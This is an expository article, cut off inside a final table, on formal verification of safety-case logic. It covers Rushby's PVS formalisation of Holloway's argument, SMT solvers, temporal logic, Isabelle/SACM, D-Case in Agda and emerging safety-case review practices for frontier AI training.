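# Formal verification of the logic of assurance arguments, and why it is rarely used

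## Assurance arguments and how their logic is checked today

An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system has some property its users need. The property is usually that the system is safe or secure enough to use in a particular setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. The practice developed in industries where a failure can kill people. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, list automotive engineering, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas among the fields whose standards or regulations require assurance cases. They also report interest in using them for medical devices and commercial aviation.

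Older methods of assurance prescribe a list of tasks. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software trustworthy, as Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. An assurance case has to supply that reason. It states a claim, presents evidence, and explains step by step why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The explanation is the part that a logician or a machine could check.

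### The parts of a case and its readers

The statements in a case are called claims. The final conclusion is the top-level claim. It rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims or on evidence such as test results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, with details invented for illustration, about how fast a company could react if attackers used its AI system for a new type of cyberattack.

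- Claim: detecting the new type of attack and taking the AI system offline takes at most 7 days.
  - Subclaim about monitoring for incidents.
  - Subclaim about revising the safety case.
  - Subclaim about the emergency protocol for taking the system down.
    - Evidence: the protocol worked in a test.
    - Side-claim: the test represented real-world conditions.
  - Side-claim: the three activities follow one another without delay.

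A side-claim, also called a warrant, states why the items beside it justify the claim above. Without the side-claim about delay, all three subclaims could be true and the system could still be running on day nine because somebody waited two days between activities. A recorded doubt of this sort is called a defeater. The defeater that Barrett and colleagues attach to the emergency protocol is that there is evidence staff will not follow it under pressure. If that is right, the successful test is much weaker evidence.

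An assurance argument has readers besides the people who approve the system. The 2007 issue of UK Defence Standard 00-56, quoted in Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), requires military contractors to maintain and refine the safety case for the life of the contract. They must include data from the system's actual use, whether the data support or refute the safety reasoning, and record the safety committee's main decisions. The amount of evidence should match the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are.

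An assurance case has to serve design engineers, certifiers, managers considering an operational change, safety engineers who track the system's performance in the field, and developers who modify the system years later. A manager who wants to use a machine in a new way needs to know what its designers assumed about use. An engineer replacing a component needs to know which claims depended on the old one. Graydon thinks demonstrating valid reasoning is at most one purpose of the argument, since people also use it to manage safety as the system changes.

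### The logical vocabulary

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal" is valid. So is "all fish can fly, a trout is a fish, therefore a trout can fly", because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The trout argument is unsound because its first premise is false.

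Both examples are deductive, meaning that if the premises of each step are true, its conclusion must be true. An inductive step only makes its conclusion likely. Graydon gives a pattern that he finds in most safety arguments: the engineers searched adequately for hazards, and they acceptably manage every hazard they found, so all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident from an unlisted hazard would refute the conclusion, but both premises would still be true. Changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard" would make the argument deductive, but the uncertainty would move into that premise, which nobody can fully verify.

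A proof checker is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given axioms, which are formulas it accepts without proof. Given the axioms "A" and "A implies B", it will accept B, but it will reject B if "A" is removed. The result does not depend on what A and B stand for, and Rushby regards this separation of reasoning from subject matter as the hallmark of logic.

In the 7-day example, Barrett and colleagues derive the conclusion with two elementary rules. Conjunction introduction joins the three subclaims into one "and" statement. Modus ponens, which infers "B" from "A" and "A implies B", then yields the 7-day claim, provided that the side-claim is read as "if all three subclaims hold, the 7-day claim holds". Given the subclaims and that conditional as axioms, a proof checker would confirm the conclusion at once. People would still have to judge whether the axioms are true,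 because the checker would confirm the conclusion even if the staff were certain to ignore the protocol.

Barrett and colleagues recommend these two rules because they are so basic that authors are very unlikely to misapply them. Human readers are also less likely to misjudge simpler steps, which leaves fewer errors for machine checking to catch.

### Two diagram notations

An assurance case can be written as prose, tables or diagrams. Two widely used diagram notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard. Both draw a case as boxes of ordinary sentences joined by arrows. According to Rushby, they look much alike apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. The methods for using them differ more. CAE users write out the justification for each step, sometimes at length, while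 GSN users rely more on the diagram to convey the overall structure.

Rushby complains that parts of both have no defined meaning. Suppose a team argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The team must also assume that the aircraft has no other mode. GSN provides one box for assumptions and another for context, but their exact meaning is unsettled, and Rushby found no tools that check how people use them. The software that practitioners had in 2015 could draw a case, edit it and exchange it with other programs, but readers had to work out for themselves whether the sentence in one box followed from the sentences in the boxes below it.

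### What "formal" can mean

GSN diagrams look more formal than prose, and people call them formal. Graydon distinguishes three properties that the word can refer to.

GSN has a fixed syntax, meaning rules about which elements may connect to which. For example, a goal (a claim) may support another goal, but a solution (an item of evidence) may not sit in the context of an "away goal" (a pointer to a claim in another part of the case). A program can enforce these rules, but they place almost no limit on the words inside the boxes, so a diagram can obey every rule and still contain a terrible argument.

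Another is the use of symbols in place of words. Graydon's example is the sentence "the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground", which becomes ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Somebody still has to explain in plain language what on_grnd and threv_en refer to.

The last is deduction in place of induction. Deduction needs no symbols, as the Socrates argument shows, and some safety engineers want strict steps written in ordinary words. Barrett and colleagues follow an approach called Natural Language Deductivism, which they place midway between everyday argument and formal proof. The deductive steps must be valid, and the inductive steps must pass a threshold of credibility that the team sets in advance. They call an argument that meets both conditions "sound", though logicians use the word more strictly. They prefer this approach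 to formal proof partly because decision-makers without technical training can follow it.

A proof checker of the kind described above needs formulas in a language with strict grammar, symbols for the claims, and steps that follow by deduction. A team that has drawn its case in GSN has met the first requirement only at the level of boxes and arrows, and still has to translate the contents of the boxes into formulas.

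### Proofs about code and proofs about arguments

Engineers sometimes use machine-checked proof in safety work, mostly on software. They write a specification in a formal language and prove that the program meets it. Graydon observes that source code is itself a formal specification, so this kind of proof relates one formal text to another. A claim such as "this aircraft is adequately safe to operate", however, is about machinery, weather and people, and cannot be turned into a statement about code.

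Graydon says the usual practice is to cite the software proof as one item of evidence. In a GSN diagram, it is a single box near the bottom, and the argument above it is written in words. Denney, Pai and Pohl went a little further in a 2012 paper that Graydon discusses. They automatically generated pieces of a safety argument from proofs that software components were correct, then joined those pieces to manually written arguments about the wider aircraft system. The proofs covered only the components. A case can therefore contain a good deal of machine-checked mathematics even if its main argument has never been machine-checked.

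Proposals to formalise assurance cases aim to prove that a conclusion about a system's safety or security follows from claims about the system. This is different from proving that code meets its specification, and aviation shows why the difference matters. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implements. A proof that the code met its specification would not have helped in those cases, because the specification itself was faulty. Formalising the argument would state the missing link as a premise, such as "if the software meets these requirements, the system is safe". The checker would show that the top-level claim follows from that premise and the others, but engineers would still have to decide whether to believe them.

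### How people review the logic

In practice, people check the logic of an assurance case by reading it. The best evidence of how they do this comes from Diemert and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years in systems assurance. Nine had worked on cases in the automotive industry, six in defence, and others in aviation, rail, nuclear power, medical devices, and oil, gas and mining. Seventeen had used structured notations such as GSN, 13 had used narrative reports, and many had used both.

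All 19 participants used some form of peer or independent review, but only five described checking step by step whether the lower claims support the claim above. Diemert and colleagues call this "interrogation", and participants tended to contrast it with reviews that check spelling, grammar or notation but not the reasoning. Of the practices described in the interviews, interrogation comes closest to a test of logic, but it is slow. One participant warned that having reviewers examine every decomposition in a good-sized GSN case becomes labour-intensive, and Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with around 500 nodes. The same participant felt that engineers trust peer review more than they should.

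Besides reading the arguments, nine participants used checklists, drawn from standards or their own experience, mostly to confirm that a case covered the topics it should. Twelve had raised defeaters against their own arguments. One participant's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of its product when it first tried this, and it found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, roughly a dozen of them hard to fix. This is evidence that ordinary review misses problems, but the participant did not say how many of the 25 were errors of logic. A proof checker would not catch problems with the quality of a test or the behaviour of an operator.

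Barrett and colleagues cite this study for a different finding, that 13 of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of numerical confidence methods, which assign probabilities to the parts of an argument and compute a probability for the top-level claim. Only two had used such a method on a real system. The participants objected that the input numbers were hard to justify and the results hard to interpret. A proof checker neither needs nor produces probabilities, so we cannot infer what the participants would think of formal logic from their dislike of numerical methods.

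### How rare formal checking is

A direct count would be difficult because real cases often include trade secrets and descriptions of remaining risks, so companies seldom publish them. Diemert and colleagues believe theirs is the first empirical study of how practitioners assess confidence in real cases. The study cannot show that nobody uses a proof checker, because they drew their sample from their own professional networks and asked open questions rather than going through a list of named methods. A participant who had once tried a proof checker might not have thought of it.

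The indirect evidence all suggests that an engineer can comply with the standards without writing a formula. The passages that Graydon quotes from Defence Standard 00-56 require a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", with suitable evidence and good records. They do not require symbolic logic or a machine-checked proof. One of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed complained that standards require engineers to prepare a case without explaining how to assess it, which leaves each organisation to rely on its existing review practices. The community standard for GSN gives the notation's syntax rules in prose and has engineers fill the boxes with natural language.

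Diagrams, by contrast, seem to have spread. Diemert and colleagues compare their results with a 2012 survey by Nair and colleagues, which found that the 52 practitioners surveyed rarely used graphical notations and preferred text. In a 2022 survey of 31 practitioners and researchers by Almendra and colleagues, 52 per cent used GSN. The samples are small and differ in make-up, so the size of the change is uncertain. If the trend is real, industry has been adopting formal syntax while still writing the content of arguments in ordinary language.

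The idea of formal checking is old enough to have caught on. Graydon found twenty papers that propose formalising arguments in some way, the earliest from 1992. Rushby made one of the more ambitious proposals in 2013, but called it deliberately speculative and suggested that researchers try it to see whether it works.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate about them as nascent. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star"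 and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

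The review process that OpenAI proposes would look familiar to a safety engineer in rail or defence. 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes it. After the training team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case's contents. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing every training run that depends on that argument.

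## Writing a safety argument in logic, step by step

Michael Holloway published a short safety argument in 2008 to illustrate ways of writing safety cases without diagrams. Rushby (2010) translated the argument into logic in *Formalism in Safety Cases* and tested it with PVS, a proof checker from his own institute, SRI International.

Holloway argues that a control system is acceptably safe, under a stated definition, because its developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every hazard they identified and have built the software to integrity levels that suit those hazards. An integrity level grades how demanding the development process was. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, reprints the fuller text, which names three hazards, H1, H2 and H3, without describing them. Formal verification is the evidence that H1 has been eliminated. The evidence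 for H2 and H3 is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. H2 would be catastrophic, and the analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year. H3 is less serious, and the limit on its probability is one in a thousand per year.

A person can follow this argument in a minute, but real safety cases are far larger. Rushby suggested imagining a sound case altered slightly so that it becomes unsound, and asking how confident you are that a reviewer would notice. He wanted engineers to formalise only the parts suited to it, so that a machine could check those parts and experts would have more time for the hazard list, the probabilities and the appeals to experience.

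### From a sentence to formulas

Rushby begins by restructuring Holloway's sentence into four statements, still in English.

1. There is a system, a context in which it operates, and a safety claim that is appropriate to both.
2. There is a set of hazards, and it contains every hazard relevant to the claim.
3. The system handles every hazard in the set.
4. If all of the above is true, the system is safe in its context.

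"Handles" covers both elimination and mitigation. Rushby moves the part about software integrity from the top level into a later definition of mitigation.

The statement about the claim becomes this formula:

`appropriate(claim, system, context)`

The words in brackets are constants, which work like proper names. `appropriate` is a predicate, a symbol that forms a true or false statement once names fill its brackets. All four symbols are uninterpreted, which means that PVS has no information about them except the axioms. The meaning of `integer`, by contrast, is built into the logic. An engineer can add a note for human readers explaining that `system` is the control system under review, but PVS doesn't use it. The advantage of leaving the symbols uninterpreted is that whatever PVS proves about them is true of anything they stand for, as long as the axioms are true of it.

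Three more symbols complete the vocabulary. `allhazards(claim, system, context)` is a function, and its value is the set of all hazards to the claim. `handles(system, h)` means that the system successfully eliminates or mitigates hazard `h`. `safe(claim, system, context)` means that the system is acceptably safe. With these, the structure of the whole argument fits into one axiom:

```
( appropriate(claim, system, context)
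  AND (FORALL h IN allhazards(claim, system, context): handles(system, h)) )
IMPLIES safe(claim, system, context)
```

The axiom means that if the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard in the set of all hazards, then the system is safe. The brackets around the `FORALL` clause matter because, if the clause ran to the end of the formula, the axiom would mean that handling any single hazard makes the system safe.

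This axiom is the argument's side-claim and an instance of a more general tactic, listing the hazards and showing that the system handles each one. Replacing the three constants with variables gives a rule that any safety case could use. Rushby hoped that engineers would build up a collection of such rules and review them as a community, so that each new case would be less of a one-off. Researchers at Adelard, the firm behind the CAE notation, had identified eight tactics by then. Holloway's example uses only one of them, and Rushby left open whether the others could be formalised effectively.

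### How reviewers record their assent

PVS still has no reason to accept that the claim is appropriate. That judgement rests on precedent, legislation and experience, and somebody will have written it up in a document. Rushby names the document `approp_claim_doc` and adds an axiom with a new predicate, `good_doc`:

`good_doc(approp_claim_doc) IMPLIES appropriate(claim, system, context)`

This axiom says that if the document about the claim is good, the claim is appropriate. The developers attach the real document to the name `approp_claim_doc`. A reviewer who reads it and is satisfied adds `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)` as a further axiom. PVS then derives `appropriate(claim, system, context)` by modus ponens, the same rule used to derive the 7-day claim in the cyberattack example.

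Rushby admits that the deduction is trivial, but he values it because it records that the document exists, what it supports and whether a reviewer has accepted it. Separate versions of `good_doc` could distinguish the developers' opinion from the reviewers'.

The hazard list enters the same way:

`good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES allhazards(claim, system, context) = {H1, H2, H3}`

In words, the axiom is that if the hazard analysis report is good, then H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. Engineers search for hazards with checklists and with structured methods such as HAZOP, in which a team goes through the design asking what would happen if something came too early, too late or in the wrong amount. The usual evidence that they have found every hazard is a document showing that they followed an accepted method. The axiom therefore lets us conclude that no hazard is missing because the reviewers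 approve of how the team searched. Graydon finds this inductive step in most safety arguments, and in Rushby's version it is a premise that PVS does not check.

Rushby also considered writing it with a predicate `ishazard`, which picks out the real hazards from the set of all possible ones. The two versions are almost logically equivalent, but he preferred `allhazards` because the alternative suggests that an objective list of potential hazards exists, and he wanted to leave the search for hazards to human judgement.

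A weakness of `good_doc` is that it does not specify what the document is good for. Graydon touches on this when he remarks that the reviewer finds the document appropriate "for some unspecified purpose". In Rushby's example, the same `hazard_doc` supports both the list of hazards and the severity of H2, so a reviewer who trusts the list but thinks the severity is wrong must either sign off on the whole document or not sign off at all. In his 2013 paper, Rushby recommends breaking large items of evidence into smaller ones and connecting them by explicit reasoning. That would fix this problem but require more formulas.

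### The rule for mitigation and the limit for H2

It remains to show that the system handles each hazard. Rushby works through H2, starting with its severity:

`good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES severity(H2) = catastrophic`

If the hazard report is good, H2 is catastrophic. The tolerable probability for any catastrophic hazard is a separate axiom:

`max_prob(catastrophic) = 1/1000000`

The limit is one in a million per year, although the formula holds only the number and leaves "per year" to the documentation.

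The next step is a general rule for what counts as mitigation, where `s` is any system and `h` is any hazard. The rule requires two conditions to hold.

- `fta(s, h) <= max_prob(severity(h))`. The probability of the hazard, according to fault tree analysis, is no higher than the limit for a hazard of that severity.
- `integrity(s, h) >= sil(severity(h))`. The integrity level of the software is at least the level that the severity calls for.

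Rushby defines `mitigate(s, h)` as the combination of the two and adds the axiom `mitigate(s, h) IMPLIES handles(s, h)`, which makes mitigating a hazard an acceptable way of handling it. The function `fta` is another uninterpreted symbol, standing for the number that the analysts reached in their fault tree analysis. PVS can compare that number with the limit but cannot check how they arrived at it.

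The last axioms concern this system. A catastrophic hazard requires integrity level 5, on an unspecified scale. If the fault tree document for H2 is good, the probability of H2 is at most one in a million. If the integrity document is good, the software has reached level 5. Once the reviewers have accepted all three documents, the derivation runs as follows.

1. The hazard report is good, so H2 is catastrophic.
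2. H2 is catastrophic, so its limit is one in a million and its required integrity level is 5.
3. The fault tree document is good, so the probability of H2 is at most one in a million, which is within the limit.
4. The integrity document is good, so the software is at level 5, which meets the requirement.
5. Both conditions hold, so the system mitigates H2 and therefore handles it.

Similar derivations for H1 and H3 show that the system handles every hazard in the set {H1, H2, H3}, and the hazard report guarantees that this set is complete. Since the claim is also appropriate, the top-level axiom yields `safe(claim, system, context)`. If the fault tree document had supported only one in 500,000, the derivation would have stopped at the comparison with the limit.

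### What PVS returns

According to Rushby, an engineer can type these formulas into PVS almost unchanged, and the check takes seconds. PVS proves that the conclusion follows from the axioms, and can also list the axioms that the proof used. For a fuller version of the example, covering all three hazards, the list contained the following:

- The top-level rule that a system is safe if it handles every hazard.
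- The rules for eliminating and mitigating a hazard.
- The axioms that tie each severity to a maximum probability and an integrity level.
- The `good_doc` axioms for the appropriateness of the claim, the identification and severity of the hazards, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the integrity level of the software.

The list shows reviewers which axioms deserve special scrutiny. In lectures from the same year, *Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) explains that a mistaken axiom threatens a conclusion only if the proof depends on it. In his experience, incorrect formalisation is the main source of error in formal verification. He mentions that others have published papers about errors in his own specifications.

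Logic can show that the formulas between the axioms and the conclusion follow from the axioms, but it can't show that the axioms are true. The table groups the formulas by who is responsible for justifying them.

| Formulas | Who or what settles them | The question |
|---|---|---|
| `mitigate(system, H2)`, `handles(system, H2)`, `safe(claim, system, context)` | PVS | Do they follow from the axioms? |
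| "5 is at least 5" and similar comparisons | PVS | Is the arithmetic right? |
| Handling every hazard makes a system safe; mitigating a hazard counts as handling it | People, once for every case that uses the rule | Is this an acceptable way to argue? |
| The limit of one in a million; level 5 for catastrophic hazards | People, usually through a standard or regulation | Is this strict enough? |
| If this document is good, H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards | Engineers who know the system and the method | Could any such document establish that? |
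| `good_doc(hazard_doc)` and the other sign-offs | The reviewers of this case | Is this document good? |

The questions left to people are harder. Rushby gives a reason to doubt one of the axioms that PVS used. He writes that the practices behind high integrity levels aim at correct software, and that there is no clear justification for matching integrity levels to failure probabilities. The mitigation rule still needs a level for each severity. PVS will apply whatever level it is given, and the proof will succeed whether or not level 5 corresponds to one failure in a million years.

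### A second version, with a fourth hazard

The 2013 paper separates evidence from reasoning more clearly. Rushby labels a formula `POSTULATE` if evidence supports it and `AXIOM` if it is a rule of reasoning. PVS treats the two words as synonyms, so the labels are only for human readers. For example, the claim that H2 is catastrophic is a postulate, while the rule that software built to level 4 is good enough for a catastrophic hazard, and level 2 for a major one, is an axiom. This version uses the levels in Holloway's text.

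As soon as Rushby started writing the formulas for this version, before PVS had checked anything, he noticed that Holloway's paragraph about software was "not well connected" to the rest of the argument. Holloway reports that the primary protection system reached integrity level 4 and the secondary system level 2, but never explains how this relates to H2 and H3. Rushby guessed that the fault tree analyses had assumed certain failure rates for the software, and that the integrity levels were meant to justify that assumption.

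PVS then proves the theorem, which Rushby calls `sysOK`. He next imagines sceptical reviewers who wonder whether H2 and H3 are independent, since two protection systems can fail on the same occasion. The developers respond by adding a new hazard, H23, in which H2 and H3 occur together. They classify it as catastrophic and add an axiom that a system that handles both H2 and H3 also handles H23. PVS proves the theorem again.

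This should not reassure the reviewers, because they asked whether handling the two hazards separately was enough, and the developers have added an axiom that assumes it is. PVS accepted the proof both before and after anyone had thought of H23, since the conclusion followed from the axioms each time. Rushby expects reviewers to object, and gives every premise a switch so that they can turn it off and see whether the proof still goes through.

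Editing the hazard list can also introduce a contradiction. If an engineer adds the new list of four hazards but forgets to delete the old list of three, the axioms imply that the same set has three members and four members. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so PVS could prove both that the system is safe and that it is not. Rushby notes in his lectures that users of some other provers avoid adding axioms for this reason. PVS users can show that the axioms don't contradict one another by exhibiting a model, which is a concrete interpretation of the symbols that makes all the axioms true.

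### Why Rushby wanted a push-button check

Rushby could have used any of several logics, and he chose mainly on practical grounds. In his 2010 paper he writes that he sees no good prospects for formal safety cases, and not much value in them, without "pushbutton automation", which would let an engineer submit the formulas and get an answer without guiding the proof by hand. He thought this was realistic because safety arguments are "large, but simple". The H2 derivation gives some support for this view, since it consists of if–then steps, substitutions and comparisons of numbers, and a bigger case might simply contain more of them. But the example covers only three hazards, and in 2013 Rushby conceded that it was too small to demonstrate the main attraction of the approach, which is that it should scale up.

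Some proponents of safety cases object to classical logic and prefer the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which gives more weight to justifying a claim than to deducing it. Rushby thinks Toulmin's approach suits ethics or aesthetics, where reasonable people can differ. He argues that a safety case concerns a designed object and starts from agreed evidence, so reasonable people ought to accept the conclusion if the argument is sound. This reply depends heavily on the evidence being agreed, and in his own example, most of what people could reasonably dispute is in the `good_doc` axioms. He acknowledges this and describes `good_doc` as a link to a warrant that lies outside the logic.

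Choosing a deductive logic involves a trade-off. Haley and colleagues, whose 2008 proposal for security arguments appears in Graydon's survey, expected a finer-grained logic to leave fewer assumptions for people to defend informally. They also warned that more expressive logics are harder to reason with, and that for some of them no program can settle every question. The table lists the main options.

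| Logic | Something it can express | How much of the checking is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas without "every" or "some", with equality and simple arithmetic | The probability of H2 is within its limit | All of it |
| First-order logic | Any system that handles every one of its hazards is safe | A program can search for a proof but may never stop |
| Linear temporal logic | Whenever an obstacle is too close, the aircraft gets clear without hitting it | All of it, for systems with finitely many states |
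| Higher-order logic | General statements about sets, properties and rules | Simple steps; people guide the harder proofs |
| Constructive type theory | A vocabulary, the rules for using it, and an argument written in it | Checking a finished proof; people mostly write the proof |

### Solvers for the simpler formulas

A logic is decidable if some program can always determine, in finite time, whether a formula follows. Formulas without "every" or "some" are decidable even if they contain uninterpreted symbols. In a small example from Rushby's lectures, `x = y`, and applying an unknown function `f` three times to `x` gives the same result as applying it once. It follows that applying `f` five times to `y` also gives `f(x)`, because five applications reduce to three, and three to one. The program can work this out without any other information about `f`, just as PVS can reason about `handles`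 without a definition of what handling a hazard involves.

The programs that do this on a large scale are SMT solvers, short for "satisfiability modulo theories". They look for values that make a set of formulas true. In another of Rushby's examples, the solver has to satisfy three conditions:

- `x ≤ y` or `y = 5`
- `x < 0` or `y ≤ x`
- `x ≠ y`

The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats each comparison as a symbol that can be true or false. It might pick `x ≤ y`, `y ≤ x` and `x ≠ y`, which satisfies the logical structure of all three conditions. An arithmetic routine then finds that these cannot all be true together. The solver records the conflict so that it never tries that combination again, and moves on to `x ≤ y`, `x < 0` and `x ≠ y`. These can all be true, for example when `x = -3` and `y = 1`.

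To check an argument, an engineer uses the solver to search for a case in which all the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. Any such case is a counterexample that the engineer can inspect, and if none exists, the conclusion follows from the axioms. According to Rushby, solvers in 2010 could often handle hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds, and an annual competition was driving rapid improvement. PVS uses a solver called Yices.

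Holloway's argument contains "every", so it needs first-order logic. That logic is undecidable, so when a conclusion does not follow, a program may search forever for a proof. Rushby considers this harmless in his example because it uses "every" only in elementary ways. Once the hazard report has fixed the set of hazards as H1, H2 and H3, "the system handles every hazard" amounts to three separate statements, and a solver can check each one. He concludes that engineers need "every" to write safety arguments, but need full automation only for the formulas without it.

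Basir, Denney and Fischer also used pure first-order logic in 2009. In a paper on medical devices that Graydon cites, Sokolsky, Lee and Heimdahl mentioned that they were exploring a version with sorts. In a sorted logic, each variable ranges over one kind of thing, so a formula that puts a hazard where a system belongs is ungrammatical.

### Temporal logic and a drone in air traffic

Rushby's formulas do not represent time. They record only whether a system handles a hazard, and the attached documents describe how events unfold. Brunel and Cazin (2012), in *Formal Verification of a Safety Argumentation*, used a logic built around time. Their example is the safe insertion of a drone into ordinary air traffic, and the system includes both the drone's controls and air traffic management. They wanted to use software to determine whether the safety argument was correct while the system was still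 a set of requirements.

They start from a structure of goals and subgoals in KAOS, a method for analysing requirements, and write each claim in linear temporal logic. Graydon reproduces the formula for the claim that the drone's "Detect and Avoid" function is correct. With brackets to make its scope clear, it is:

`G ( d_obstacle < d_min → ( d_obstacle ≠ 0 U d_obstacle > d_min ) )`

`G` means "at all times" and `U` means "until". `d_obstacle` is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and `d_min` is the minimum permitted distance. The formula means that whenever the drone is closer to an obstacle than the minimum, the distance stays above zero until it is above the minimum again. In this logic, "until" also requires that the distance eventually rise above the minimum, so a drone that hovered too close to a mast forever would violate the claim even if it never touched the mast.

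This formula is much more informative than an uninterpreted predicate such as `correct(detect_and_avoid)`. An engineer can disagree with it, for instance because it sets no deadline for getting clear. A program can check whether the formulas for the subgoals imply it. Temporal logic is much less suited to the other half of Rushby's example, in which a reviewer accepts a document. Graydon also notes that Brunel and Cazin offer no evidence that an entire safety argument can be written in this form.

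### Isabelle/SACM

PVS works in higher-order logic, which allows statements about properties and sets as well as about individual things. Rushby found this convenient because a set of hazards can be written as a predicate that is true of its members. The most developed assurance tool that uses higher-order logic is Isabelle/SACM, from a group centred on the University of York.

Isabelle is an interactive theorem prover, in which a person directs the proof and automatic tools fill in many of the steps. SACM, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, is a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. Its definitions of the elements of an assurance case cover both GSN and CAE. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) explains that SACM lets authors write claims in formal as well as natural languages, fix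 a controlled vocabulary, and trace evidence to the engineering files it came from.

*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) combines assurance cases with formal proof in Isabelle and tries the result on part of a security case. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) extends that work. An author can write a claim in ordinary English and insert a link to a theorem. Isabelle checks that the theorem exists and is a theorem rather than, say, a definition. If somebody later changes the theorem or its proof, Isabelle rechecks the document automatically.

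Their test case was Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area. It reads a visitor's card, checks a fingerprint if necessary, and unlatches the door or refuses entry. The Isabelle model has 60 state variables, 38 top-level operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that must hold at all times. The team proved several hundred small results to show that the operations preserve the invariants. They then proved three security properties for which the original developers had given only semi-formal arguments. They also found that the original specification lacked a few invariants that the proofs needed.

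This is far more machine-checked mathematics than Rushby's example contains, but most of it concerns the behaviour of the door system. The claims and the links between them belong to Isabelle's document layer and are not formulas of the logic. Isabelle checks that each link is well formed and that everything it points to exists. Unlike PVS, which derives `safe`, it does not derive the top-level claim from the subclaims. The designers meant the tool to combine formal and informal material, because people have to validate any formal model by informal means. Nemouchi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that assurance cases can "rarely" be fully formalised, and a year later Foster and colleagues, mostly the same people, changed "rarely" to "never".

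### D-Case in Agda

A Japanese project instead put the argument itself into Agda, a formal language for writing both programs and proofs. Agda's logic is constructive type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If an engineer gives this function a proof of something other than A, Agda rejects the program, much as an ordinary compiler rejects an attempt to multiply a number by a name.

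Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, treat an assurance case as a theory, which sets out the vocabulary and basic assumptions, together with a proof in that theory. They argue that GSN and CAE do not make such assumptions explicit enough. Their approach also formalizes more of the meaning of words than Rushby's example does. Kanagawa University's *オープンシステム・ディペンダビリティのための形式アシュランスケース・フレームワーク* (2016), the final report of a later project led by Kinoshita, explains that the type of a term can include axioms that govern its meaning.

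The early tool, D-Case in Agda, had two settings, one for the property that a case should establish and one for the system's technical field. The later project fixed the property as "open systems dependability", roughly the ability to keep delivering a service, and to account for it, while the system's purpose and surroundings change. It also put the vocabulary and the argument, which D-Case in Agda had not clearly separated, into different modules, and turned recurring argument patterns into reusable functions.

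One pattern, which the team developed for car systems, deals with the step from a general specification to a detailed one. Suppose engineers split a function B into B1, B2 and B3, but forget to write a specification for B3. Even if B1 and B2 work perfectly, B will fail. The pattern requires engineers to prove, before anyone builds anything, that meeting the detailed specifications is enough to meet the general one. Without a specification for B3, they cannot complete the proof, so they learn that something is missing. Because these proofs are laborious, the team proposed templates with the proof already done, where engineers only fill in the particulars.

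The team also worked with the city of Hiratsuka on its disaster plan. The whole plan was too large and complex to formalise, so they focused on supplying drinking water after a disaster. They broke this work into 37 tasks, such as checking the emergency tanks and driving water trucks to the shelters, and recorded for each who does what, for whom, where, when and why. They then organised the argument around three steps of deciding to supply water, preparing to supply it and supplying it.

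Agda checks a finished argument automatically, but somebody has to write it as a program first. Researchers at Kanagawa University had planned to measure the framework's usefulness by having experts in car systems and disaster planning write cases with it. The experts found formal cases too difficult to write, and the researchers did not know enough about either field to write realistic ones themselves, so the evaluation was hard to carry out.

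## What the translation changes or leaves out

PVS showed that Rushby's conclusion follows from his axioms, but it could not check the axioms against the English argument he started from. Somebody has to read the two versions side by side to find out whether they mean the same thing.

### The English beside the formulas

Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* presents the argument first as a single sentence and then as several paragraphs of prose. The table pairs phrases from both versions with Rushby's 2010 formulas.

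| English | Formula | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "all identified hazards" | `FORALL h IN allhazards(claim, system, context)` | Strengthened |
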